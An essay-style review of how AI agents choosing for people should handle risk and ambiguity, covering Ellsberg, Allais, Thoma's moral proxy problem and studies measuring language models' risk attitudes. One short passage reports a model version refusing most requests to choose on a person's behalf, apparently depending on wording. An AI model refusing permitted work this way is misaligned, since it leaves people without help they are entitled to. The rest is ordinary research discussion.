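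Gilboa and his co-authors give a more serious example, in which a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine will prevent deaths from a virus but may cause some deaths, and nobody knows either probability. They deny that it would be rational to pick numbers and act as if they were known. The official can follow the usual practice unless there is good reason to depart from it, or can choose the option whose worst case is least bad. They admit that the first rule favours the status quo for no good reason and that the second violates the sure-thing principle, and they think that sometimes no choice is perfectly rational.

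They also find the sure-thing principle less convincing in some settings than in others. In the 90-ball urn, the payoffs agree if the ball is yellow, and the principal will see whether it is. To apply the sure-thing principle to Ellsberg's two urns, she has to consider the case where the urns would have produced different colours. She draws from only one urn, so she never finds out whether they would have. Most choices that people delegate are like the two urns in this respect. For example, a patient who takes one drug doesn't learn how the other would have worked.

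This seems to be the strongest argument on the principal's side, and it is stronger for a new vaccine or an untested investment than for the 90-ball urn. The even prior has some support in the urn because nothing distinguishes black from yellow, but the vaccine and the investment have no such symmetry.

Whether people keep these preferences after an explanation is largely unknown. Ellsberg reported that otherwise reasonable people didn't wish to follow Savage's axioms even on reflection, while Al-Najjar and Weinstein predicted that anyone sophisticated enough to foresee the consequences would give up ambiguity aversion. None of them ran an experiment to test this. *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, the German study in which short arguments moved people in both directions, used only known probabilities, as did the Ohio and Bonn experiments on choosing rules. An agent that overrides its principal's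 ambiguity aversion therefore can't claim that she would probably approve.

### Whose beliefs count?

Savage's theory divides a choice into beliefs about what will happen and tastes about the results. This suggests taking the tastes from the principal and the beliefs from whoever knows most. Ambiguity aversion makes beliefs and tastes harder to tell apart. If the principal bets on red over black, she may think black balls are scarce, or she may dislike not knowing how many there are. Her second choice distinguishes between these explanations, because someone who thought black was scarce would then bet on "red or yellow" over "black or yellow".

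Suppose the agent has records of earlier draws from the urn. Its best estimate is that 36 of the 90 balls are black, but the records are consistent with any number from 27 to 45. It has to choose between a bet that pays 100 if a black ball is drawn and one that pays 95 if a red ball is drawn.

| Beliefs used in the score | Chance of black | 100 on black | 95 on red | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
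| The principal's, if she thinks black and yellow equally likely | 33.3% | 33.3 | 31.7 | Black, by 1.7 |
| The agent's estimate | 40% | 40.0 | 31.7 | Black, by 8.3 |
| The actual contents, if 27 balls are black | 30% | 30.0 | 31.7 | Red, by 1.7 |

Scoring by the actual contents would penalize the agent for something it couldn't have known. If the score used the principal's beliefs instead, the agent would get no credit for reading the records, and those beliefs may be bad. Gilboa and colleagues point out that a person who is certain smoking is harmless can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and never change her mind, whatever the evidence.

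That leaves the agent's estimate, which the evaluator can't accept unchecked, because an agent scored by its own beliefs loses nothing as long as it acts on them, however wrong they are. The score should use the best estimate that the agent's information supports, and the evaluator can check separately whether events the agent rates at 40% happen about 40% of the time. For the same reason, a match rate based on what the principal chose before she heard about the records is weak evidence of whether the agent served her.

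She may hear about the records and still not trust the estimate, perhaps because she can't inspect them or suspects that whoever is offering the bet supplied them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's bookmaker is a good reason to take that suspicion seriously. If her reluctance comes from a belief about the agent, a record of accurate estimates should change it. If she would avoid the bet on black even after seeing one, her reluctance is closer to a taste, and the case for overriding it is weaker.

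### Estimate, caution or a question

The agent could use its estimate and bet on black. If its estimates are accurate on average and their errors are unrelated, this policy earns the most over many decisions. Errors don't average out over repeated bets on the same urn, because every bet relies on the same estimate. An agent that compares many options also tends to pick those it has overestimated, so it should expect its choice to do somewhat worse than estimated.

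The agent could instead apply the principal's caution to the range. Under the strict worst-case rule, the bet on black is worth 30, so the agent takes the bet that pays 95 on red, which is worth 31.7. This gains her 1.7 if there are 27 black balls, but costs her 8.3 if there are 36 and 18.3 if there are 45. The result also depends heavily on how the agent sets the range. If it reports every possibility it can't rule out, nearly every unfamiliar option will look worthless.

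Her caution may be milder than that. Suppose that, before anyone mentioned records, she would have accepted as little as 80 on red in place of 100 on black. If she treated every mixture as possible, this implies a weight of 0.6 on the worst case under Hurwicz's rule. With that weight and the agent's range, the bet on black is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38, so she should now take black, and an agent that copied her earlier choice would wrongly pick red.

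But the same answer also fits a strict worst-case chooser who was sure that the urn held at least 24 black balls. If she adopts the agent's range, she values black at 30 and takes the 95 on red. These principals make the same choices about the original urn but want the agent to make opposite ones.

The remaining policy is to report the range of probabilities and ask the principal what she prefers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) supports something similar for a different kind of uncertainty. It proves, within its model, that when the human's rationality is limited, a machine will stay under her supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants. The agent at the urn may know what she wants and be unsure about the balls, but it is also unsure how she feels about a range,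 and it can find out by asking. The paper adds that people who must choose between options they can't compare may answer differently each time, which the machine will mistake for irrationality. The agent should therefore let her say that she can't decide.

Constant questions would defeat the purpose of delegating, but most are unnecessary. The 95 on red is the better bet only if there are fewer than 29 black balls. If the records had shown at least 29, black would be the better bet at every probability in the range, and even a strict worst-case chooser would take it. The agent needs to ask only when the range includes probabilities on both sides of the break-even point and the bets differ enough to be worth her time. When it can't reach her, it should use her earlier choices to estimate how cautious she is about a range of probabilities, rather than assume the worst case for her.

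## Does the answer change when one system chooses for many people?

So far, the agent has chosen for one principal at a time. But one AI model can choose for thousands of people, and the developer who sets its attitude to risk decides how it will gamble for all of them. This raises what Johanna Thoma calls the moral proxy problem, which is whether an artificial agent stands in for the individual user or for the designer or regulator who controls many such agents at once. Thoma argues that the answer determines how the agent should treat risk.

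In her rescue case, the choice is between saving one person for certain and taking a 50% chance of saving three. In her driving case, staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two. Her defence of the cautious choice applies when the system stands in for a single coordinator or driver, who would rarely face such a choice more than once.

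A designer's decision covers many such choices. Thoma imagines a decision that fixes the same choice in 100 rescues or 100,000 lane changes, where each result is independent of the others.

| Decision | Cautious policy | Risk-neutral policy | Chance that the risk-neutral policy does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rescues | 100 people saved | 150 saved on average | about 0.04% |
| 100,000 lane changes | 300 deaths on average | 200 deaths on average | about 0.01% |

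Thoma considers the cautious policy unreasonable at this scale. She thinks agents that stand in for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in each individual choice.

### How many cases does it take?

Over n independent rescues, the expected number of people saved grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only with √n. A gamble with a 50% chance of saving three people saves 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Over 1,000 rescues, the gamble saves about 1,500 people, with a standard deviation of 47, so it is virtually certain to save more than the cautious policy, which saves one person per rescue, or 1,000 in total.

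The result is much less secure when the gamble is only slightly better. With a 34% chance of saving three, the average is only 1.02 and the standard deviation is 1.42. Over 1,000 rescues, the average is 1,020 and the standard deviation is 45, so the gamble beats the cautious policy only about two times in three. For 99% confidence, the average gain has to be 2.33 standard deviations:

0.02n = 2.33 × 1.42√n, which gives n ≈ 27,000.

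With a 50% chance, about 50 rescues are enough.

A regulator can therefore look at the total and still be cautious. Suppose she values every life equally and has Buchak's risk function r(p) = p². She values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent tries, which for a bell curve is the mean minus 0.56 standard deviations. She turns down a single rescue gamble whether the chance of success is 50% or 34%. At 50%, she accepts a package of three or more. At 34%, she values 1,000 gambles at about 995 lives and still prefers the cautious policy. She accepts the gambles only when there are about 1,600 of them.

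### Samuelson's objection

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred. Samuelson argued that these choices are inconsistent with maximising expected utility if the colleague would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. The last toss would then lower his expected utility whatever the results of the first 99, so 100 tosses are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. A loss over 100 tosses is very unlikely, but it could be as large as $10,000.

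The rescue gamble has the same structure, because it saves either two more people than the certain rescue or one fewer. Thoma accepts that refusing one gamble but taking a hundred is hard to reconcile with expected utility, but replies that nobody has to do both, since the user faces one choice and the designer faces the whole series. This answers the charge of inconsistency, though the designer may still have to say how she would treat a single case.

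Samuelson's condition is also very demanding when the outcomes are lives. Let d₁ be the utility of saving the first person, d₂ the utility of saving the second, and so on. A regulator who prefers the certain rescue however many people she has already saved must value each life at more than the next two together. If S is the sum of all the d's, adding up these conditions gives

S < 2d₁ + d₂ < 3d₁.

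A reasonable regulator can refuse one gamble without being committed to refusing a hundred. That commitment would require her to value saving any number of people less than three times as much as saving one. She would then have to save one person for certain rather than take a 33% chance of saving a million, and hardly anyone is that cautious.

Samuelson noted that someone who would accept single tosses at a higher income can find a long series of them acceptable. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, reports that Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, and others later gave examples of expected-utility maximisers who accept many bets together that they would refuse singly. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, describes a planner who counts each loss at three times its size. This planner values an even chance of losing 1 or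 gaining 2 at −0.5, but values three independent such bets together at +0.75.

Another of Samuelson's warnings applies to Thoma's appeal to near-certainty. The rule "choose whatever will probably leave you better off" can rank options in a circle. Suppose bet X has a 51% chance of winning 1 and a 49% chance of losing 100, and bet Z has a 51% chance of losing 1 and a 49% chance of winning 100. X will probably do better than not betting, and not betting will probably do better than Z. But Z does better than X about 74% of the time.

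Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, adds that learning that a worse result is improbable may not move a risk-averse person, since risk aversion can consist in weighting bad results by more than their probability. Zhao argues instead that, over a long enough series of decisions, everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer a policy of maximising expected value. The decisions can differ, and some can be ones that other people face. The regulator with r(p) = p² fits this account, although at 34% her series has to be long.

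### Errors that copies share

All of these calculations assume that the risks are independent. Stefánsson shows that bundling bets can fail to help without this assumption. A planner with r(p) = p² values a single 50/50 bet on losing 1 or gaining 2 at −0.25, and three independent ones together at about +0.09. If the three bets always win or lose together, their combined value is −0.75, the same as three times the value of a single bet.

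When copies of one model assess accidents on different roads, their errors are related even if the accidents are unrelated, because copies that receive similar reports will tend to make similar mistakes. A thousand human coordinators will misjudge accidents in different ways, so some of their errors will cancel out.

Suppose the model estimates a 34% chance of saving three people, but because of an undetected flaw the true rate is equally likely to be 29% or 39%. The overall chance for a single rescue is still 34%. But over 100,000 rescues, the gambles will save either about 87,000 people or about 117,000, compared with 100,000 under the cautious policy. The risk-neutral policy now does worse half the time, and adding more rescues doesn't reduce that chance. In a long series, the regulator with r(p) = p² values each gamble at about 0.945 lives, so she never accepts.

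A shared error of this size matters much less when the gamble is clearly better. If the model's estimate is 50% and the true rate is 45%, the gamble still saves 1.35 people on average. Shared errors undermine only the argument that the risk-neutral policy is almost certain to do better. They don't matter to a designer who is risk-neutral for another reason, because they leave the expected number of lives saved unchanged.

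The designer can also learn from the results, which a single user can't easily do. After 1,000 rescues, a true success rate of 29% would produce about 290 successes and a rate of 39% about 390. That difference is far too large to be chance, so she could tell which rate was right and change the policy if necessary. This is a good reason to introduce such a system gradually rather than commit to 100,000 rescues at once.

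### Whose gains and whose losses?

Even when risks are independent, a better total doesn't necessarily benefit each person. Suppose an agent takes an 80% chance of 4,000 instead of a sure 3,000 for each of 1,000 clients. Their expected total rises from 3 million to 3.2 million, and the chance that they receive less than 3 million in total is below 1 in 10,000. But about 200 clients will get nothing, and the others' winnings don't compensate them.

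Samuelson similarly argues that an insurer's owners become safer by dividing the risk among more people, not just by insuring more ships, which also raises the most the insurer could lose. If the 1,000 clients agreed to share their winnings equally, each would receive about 3,200, and almost certainly more than 3,000. Without such an agreement, each client faces the same gamble she would have faced alone.

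One person can get a similar benefit from repetition. A principal who takes the 80% chance of 4,000 a hundred times has about a 9% chance of ending up with less than 300,000, and all the gains and losses are hers. Thoma accepts that repetition can be a reason for risk neutrality even when the agent acts for one user. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, goes further and argues that, on common assumptions about planning, Buchak's theory recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, disagrees and defends theories that allow risk aversion.

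The principal may still find the repeated gamble hard to carry out. Stefánsson points out that someone who knows she will refuse the last bet may reason backwards and refuse them all. A fixed instruction to the agent avoids this problem, as it does in the two-round game.

Adding results across people is harder to justify. Stefánsson describes a physician with 100 patients and a treatment that is equally likely to lower each patient's wellbeing by one unit or raise it by two. He thinks a moderately cautious physician should treat all of them, because total wellbeing is almost certain to rise. He concedes that some moral views reject this, including one that always gives priority to whoever would end up worst off. About 50 patients will be harmed, and if each of them would have refused the treatment, the physician has overruled them to benefit others. Zhao also acknowledges that combining value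 across individuals is a controversial assumption.

The rescue policy can be justified without adding up lives. Suppose there is one person in the first accident and three in the second, and a citizen is equally likely to be any of the four. She has a 25% chance of being saved if the centre always makes the certain rescue, and a 37.5% chance if it always gambles. However cautious she is, she should prefer the gamble, because only two outcomes matter to her, being saved or not, and the gamble makes being saved more likely. This is true even if all the rescues succeed or fail together.

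A public rescue service can give that reason to everyone it might have to save. The developer of an investment agent can't give a similar reason to the clients who got nothing, because each of them would have preferred the sure 3,000. The money also doesn't belong to the developer, who has no obvious right to trade one client's losses against another's gains.

Choosing for many people can even be a reason for more caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that Buchak's cautious rule for an agent that doesn't know a person's attitude to risk also covers choices for several people. The developer would reach opposite conclusions from Buchak's rule and from the argument about totals. Buchak's rule seems better for the clients' own savings, and letting each client set her own level of risk would be better still.

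### What each answer costs

Thoma doesn't say which view is right, but suggests in a blog post for the London School of Economics that the answer may vary by context.

If self-driving cars stand in for their individual users, they may be cautious, and the 100,000 lane changes will cause about 300 deaths instead of 200. Designers would have to disregard the extra deaths they can foresee, and regulators would have to allow them. But no company or government would impose one attitude to risk on people who reasonably disagree. Thoma finds this argument promising and notes that anyone who wants users to choose their car's ethical settings should also let them choose its attitude to risk.

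If the cars choose on behalf of designers or regulators, fewer people will probably die, but the cars will make choices that their users would reject even after careful thought. Companies or governments will also control decisions that individuals used to make. Users may feel responsible for what their cars do, and they will have to live with the memory of it.

In a seminar talk, Thoma argues that calling it paternalistic to impose a risk-neutral setting on users begs the question, because the objection works only if the decision was the user's to make. It also matters who is at risk. The lane change endangers a person at the roadside and two people in another car, none of whom has delegated anything to the user's agent. The user's attitude to risk should count for much less in deciding what happens to them than in deciding what happens to her own savings.

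Many writers hold that designers and users share responsibility for what an artificial agent does. Thoma thinks the difference between their perspectives makes this harder to defend. It seems unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths if they built cautious cars because users wanted them. When a risk-neutral rescue system gambles and saves nobody, it also seems unfair to blame the local authority that used it, because the authority might have preferred to save one person for certain.

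Thoma also argues that the parties can't negotiate a compromise until they agree whether they are deciding one case or thousands. That seems too strong, because a regulator and a user could describe the problem differently and still accept the same rule. For instance, they could agree that the agent must be risk-neutral about harm to strangers but can be as cautious as the user likes with her own money.

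## How well do current AI agents choose for people?

An agent can match its principal's attitude to risk only if it can find out what that attitude is. She can describe it, or the agent can infer it from choices she has already made. Ellis and Huang compared these two sources in an online experiment with 267 American adults, run between February and April 2026.

For each participant, one agent received only her 13 earlier choices between lotteries, and another received only her written instruction. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often these agents and three other predictors matched her choices from 13 new pairs.

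| Basis for predicting the new choices | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Claude, with no information about the participant | 65% |
| Claude, with her written instruction | 71% |
| Claude, with a description that Claude wrote from her past choices | 73% |
| Claude, with her 13 past choices | 74% |
| Expected-utility model fitted to her 13 past choices | 75% |

With no information about a person, Claude matched about 8.5 of their 13 choices. Seeing the person's past choices raised that to 9.6. Claude matched less than half a choice more per person with past choices than with instructions, but the difference was too consistent across participants to be chance. With past choices, it matched 99% of answers on the two easy questions, where one option was clearly better, and about 70% on the other 11.

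Two of a participant's 13 choices worked as well as her instruction, as long as they came from the harder questions. With two choices from easier questions, the match rate was only 68%.

Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, while the descriptions Claude wrote averaged 1,546 and did about as well as the choices themselves. So text can convey people's preferences, even if most participants didn't manage to write theirs down.

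But an instruction can also differ from a person's choices because it describes how she wants to choose. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often broke rules they had asked to follow. If that happened here too, an agent that followed the instruction would lose points for doing what the participant asked. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her statements and choices differ, for instance because she gives too much weight to the present.

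### Predicting people who break the axioms

Six of the 13 questions in each round tested for Allais-type violations, in two sets of three. In one first-round set, the first two questions used the same probabilities as the 3,000/4,000 pair. The third was a choice between the smaller prize for sure and a gamble with a 20% chance of the larger prize, a 75% chance of the smaller and a 5% chance of nothing. An expected-utility maximiser takes either the safer option in all three questions or the riskier option in all three.

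Three quarters of the participants broke this pattern at least once in the first round. Yet the expected-utility model, which describes each person's caution with a single number and treats everything else as random error, predicted their new choices as well as Claude did. Ellis and Huang also fitted prospect theory, which allows for the violations, and got similar results.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because someone who violates expected utility within such a set gives two answers of one kind and one of the other. An expected-utility model that predicts the more frequent answer still gets two of the three right, so violations in both sets could cause as few as two wrong predictions out of 13. Prospect theory can also fit the third answer, but 13 choices are few for estimating its extra parameters, which may cancel out the advantage. Participants also saw each lottery's average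 payment on the screen, which may have pushed their choices towards ones that expected utility predicts easily.

The 75% match rate is poor evidence for the expected-utility standard. The fitted expected-utility model treats a violator's odd answer as a mistake, while prospect theory treats it as part of what she wants or how she sees the odds. Both predict her choices about equally well, so the match rate can't show whether the answer was a mistake.

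Agents with similar scores can also make different choices. Claude with past choices agreed with the expected-utility model on only 80% of questions. Each question had two options, so whenever the two agents disagreed, exactly one matched the participant's choice. Since their scores were similar, each must have matched in about half of those cases. A participant who switched from one agent to the other would expect about the same match rate but get a different lottery on one question in five.

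The agents matched people's choices less often when those people broke the axioms more often. Ellis and Huang counted up to four Allais-type patterns per person, in the usual direction or the reverse. Each additional pattern was associated with a match rate 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent using instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent using past choices. They estimate that the agent using instructions matches 77% of the choices of a person with no such patterns and 61% for a person with all four. For the agent using past choices, the rates are 78% and 68%.

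Carelessness could explain part of this decline. A participant who tossed a coin for every answer would show two of the four patterns on average, and no agent could match more than half of her new choices on average. But carelessness should also narrow the gap between the two agents by pulling both towards 50%, and the gap grew. Ellis and Huang suggest that these participants have more complicated preferences, which they find harder to describe than to act on. Someone who fits prospect theory has to explain how she weights probabilities as well as how much she values each amount, while someone who satisfies expected utility only has to explain how much she values each amount.

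### Which agent would people pick?

Ellis and Huang also asked participants which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that matched them better, which is not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. Most people picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. On average, those who chose the agent with their instruction expected it to do better than the other agent, but it did worse.

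Past choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, but one question is worth nearly eight percentage points, so luck probably decided which worked better for many of them. Even a well-informed person might not have picked the better option much more often than the participants did. Still, the result gives an evaluator little reason to treat a principal's choice of agent as evidence that the agent suits her.

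Replacing Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave similar results. GPT's match rate was 71% with its own descriptions of people's choices and 74% with Claude's descriptions, so GPT's descriptions were less useful.

The two models differed more when the instruction and the past choices pointed to different options. In these conflicts, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT 49%. For Claude, conflicts arose on a quarter of the questions. Since past choices were three points more accurate than the instruction overall, they must have been right in about 56% of these conflicts, but Claude followed the instruction more often.

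That is a weakness under the own-choice standard, though a principal who wrote an instruction may well want the agent to follow it. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to how the two companies train their models, which is plausible but hard to establish from one model per company.

### What do models assume about a person they don't know?

An agent with no information about its principal must use some default. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the defaults of nine models. In one experiment, a model chose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The team varied the sure number to find the model's certainty equivalent. The tokens went to the model itself, another AI system or a person. When choosing for a person, the model had to estimate what she would prefer.

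The gamble pays 10 tokens on average. A model that maximises the average payoff will choose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but may take a sure 10, so a measured value of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. In a further test, each token was worth $10 to the person.

| Model | For itself | For a person | Change when tokens were worth money to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | +0.39 |
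| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | none detected |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | none detected |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | −0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | none detected |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | −0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | none detected |

Five of the nine models (Kimi, Opus, GLM, Gemini and Llama) were reliably more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction, even when the tokens stood for money.

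The experiment involved no real users, so it can't show which default is closest to what people want. As a rough comparison, the 1992 prospect-theory parameters put a typical person's certainty equivalent for this gamble at about 7.5 tokens, close to the values for Kimi and Opus. GPT-5.6 Sol would gamble for this person even when the alternative was a certain 8 or 9 tokens, which the person would prefer. None of the nine models is more cautious than this typical person, so none follows Buchak's advice to choose for a stranger as the most cautious reasonable person would.

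The figures for Opus also depend on how the team asked the question. Opus 5 was the least stable of four frontier models by Mikaelson and colleagues' own measure, although they describe it as the most stable. They measure stability by how much a model's certainty equivalent varies, and when they repeated the same question, the variation was 0.31 tokens for Opus and below 0.04 for the other three. Showing all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved Opus's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, more than the difference between choosing for itself and choosing for a person.

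### The drift towards risk neutrality

Newer models mostly choose more in line with the average payout than older ones do. For the same gamble, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues then compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families on 21 tasks, including decisions about medicine, farming and public transport. In four of the families, task details shifted the older model's attitude to risk in 5 to 13 of the tasks, but shifted the newer model's in at most one.

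The older models could already calculate expected values. In most cases where they chose the option with the lower expected value, their explanations stated the expected value, usually correctly, but then gave more weight to something in the story. Newer models more often go straight from the calculation to the choice. Among GPT's answers that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that never discussed the situation rose from 35% to 93%. This evidence comes from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they reach their choices.

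An agent of this kind values years of a patient's life much as it values tokens. In the medical task, one treatment gives patients an equal chance of living 15 more years or 2 more years, an average of 8.5. A risk-neutral model recommends it over a treatment that reliably gives 8 years, without accounting for how the patient feels about the risk.

A model that is risk-neutral at small stakes may not be at large ones. The team also offered models gambles with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times an average amount, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average to avoid the gamble. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% at $10 and 15% at $10 million. A principal with square-root utility would give up 6.7% at every stake. For her, GPT-5.6 Sol takes too much risk with small sums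 and about the right amount with very large ones, and a test using only small sums would not show this difference.

Opus 5 was the main exception to the drift. It was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, including one about a pension fund for schoolteachers, where GPT-5.6 and Gemini were cautious too. The choice was between a fund with a fixed annual return for ten years and one with an equal chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. Opus often acknowledged that the risky fund had the higher average return but argued that a shortfall would hurt the teachers more than a surplus would help them, and that they hadn't agreed to the gamble. A human trustee might give similar reasons, but they didn't always determine Opus's choice. With the fixed return at 5%, it picked the safe fund in one run and the risky fund in another.

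In the pension question, a model's measured risk attitude also depends on whether the evaluator averages returns or final sums. Mikaelson and colleagues count a model as risk-neutral if it switches funds when the fixed return is 7%, the average of 12% and 2%. But a dollar grows to $3.11 at 12% and $1.22 at 2%, so the average final sum is $2.16. A fixed return of 8.0% would be needed to match that. A saver whose utility is the logarithm of her final wealth, which makes her fairly cautious, would switch at 6.9%, so the benchmark would classify her as almost exactly risk-neutral.

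Opus 5.5, the next version, refused 69% of the requests to choose tokens for a person and 33% of those in the realistic scenarios about human affairs. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 requests. The wording of a request seems to affect whether Opus 5.5 refuses more than the decision itself does. On one task about an AI system's autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

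All of these gambles had even odds. So the results show how cautious the models are, but not whether they would overweight small chances or make the choices most people make in the Allais problem, whether for themselves or for someone else.

### Do models expect people to be too rational?

In 2024, Liu and co-authors reported that language models expect people to be more rational than people really are. An agent with that belief would misjudge the person it chooses for most often on questions where the rational choice differs from the one that person would make. Several newer models expect people to be more cautious than a risk-neutral chooser, which may be an improvement. But expected utility allows for caution, so this doesn't show that the models expect people to break the axioms.

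Some later experiments examined what models choose for themselves, which matters if an agent uses its own judgment as a guide to people's. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between lotteries. The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of someone who maximises the average payoff. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people.

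None of the leading models in either group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. The gap would probably be smaller on everyday questions, because Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of lotteries, modelled on the classic pairs that lead people to violate expected-utility theory.

Conversational models were also more sensitive than people to whether the wording described amounts as gains or losses. Such an agent might therefore be easier for a seller to manipulate through wording than the person it represents. The wording hardly affected the reasoning models.

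The models' choices also depended on how the information was presented. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, all the leading models chose more like people and less like payoff maximisers. The change was modest for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. People moved the other way, towards the higher average payoff. An investment agent often has past returns instead of stated probabilities, so its choices in tests that state the probabilities may not predict well what it will do for a client.

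Telling a model to think like a person doesn't seem to help much. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the average payout, so the average is infinite, but people will usually pay only a small amount.

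Most of the models at first seemed to answer as people do when asked what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. In one setting, 26 of the 28 named a finite sum, and the median was $10. The game was then limited to 20 tosses, which removes the enormous prizes and can only make the game worse, so a person should offer no more than before. But the limit also makes the average payout easy to calculate, and 26 of the 28 models now offered that average, $21.

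Asking the models to answer as human decision makers often lowered their bids but left most of these patterns unchanged. Huang and colleagues judged the answers against patterns they expected from earlier research on people. Their study therefore shows more clearly that the models' low first bids were misleading than how much the models differ from any real group.

### Giving an agent a client's risk profile

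Financial advisers usually summarise a client's attitude to risk in a short profile. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested several ways to make small open models follow such a profile. Prompts that called for caution or boldness moved the models' answers in the right direction on a financial planners' questionnaire. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 22.7 under a neutral prompt, 15.9 under a cautious one and 44.6 under an aggressive one. Such prompts are too crude for a client who is only slightly more cautious than average.

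Wang and colleagues next used a formula to generate an imaginary client's choices and gave each model up to 40 of them as examples. The examples didn't improve the models' predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 learned something useful from just two examples, so the failure probably reflects the limits of small models from that period more than the limits of learning from examples in general.

Further training on the imaginary client's choices worked much better. The best model matched 92.6% of the new choices of a client based on prospect theory. Even the formula that generated those choices could match only 94.7% of them, because it included random errors. But the formula used only prospect theory's treatment of gains and losses, along with the true probabilities, so apart from random errors this client satisfies the independence axiom. The result therefore doesn't show that training can teach a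 model to follow a principal who makes the Allais choices. A real client will also soon get tired of answering questions, so she can't supply as many training examples as a formula can.

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) also used simulated clients, and asked a language model to recommend options in new decisions. The model learned some clients' preferences reliably but persistently failed with others. An average score across clients would hide these failures. One advantage of simulating clients over asking real people is that the evaluator knows each client's preferences exactly, and so can tell when a sensible-looking recommendation is bad for that client.

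In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), models followed individual attitudes to risk well in simple tasks but less well in complex ones, where they took too many risks. Training them on descriptions of people paired with those people's attitudes to risk improved the results. The study covered only two models, from the Llama and OLMo families, so newer systems may do better without such training.

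A profile based on one kind of decision may not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues trained models on lotteries over money, then gave them a questionnaire about risks in five areas of life. The training changed the models' answers about financial risks considerably, but changed their answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life much less. People's attitudes to risk also differ between areas, so an agent shouldn't assume that someone who takes risks with investments wants a risky medical treatment. But an agent that has learned only how its principal invests will fall back on its default when it has to choose her treatment.

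## How should an evaluation of a delegated agent be designed?

An agent's score depends on what the evaluator counts as a right answer. Existing tests of how language models handle risk use very different answer keys, so the same agent can pass one test and fail another.

In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) generated 24,500 multiple-choice questions about economic decisions, each with one correct option based on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Ellis and Huang instead count an agent's answer as correct if it matches the participant's own choice. Mikaelson and colleagues have no correct answers and measure how cautious a model is.

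| Test | A typical item | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| STEER | $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45, then a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45 | Choices that fit the axioms |
| Ellis and Huang | A 95% chance of a smaller prize or a 91% chance of a larger one | Whatever the participant chose |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | A sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens or a 50% chance of 20 tokens | Nothing (the result is the sure amount at which the model stops gambling) |

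The STEER item is the 3,000/4,000 pair with different prizes, so an agent that copied the popular choices would fail it. Choosing the safer option both times would satisfy the axioms, and so would choosing the riskier option both times. Where the axioms allow more than one answer, Raman and colleagues assume linear utility for money, which would make the riskier option correct both times. They chose this assumption for simplicity and don't claim it is always right.

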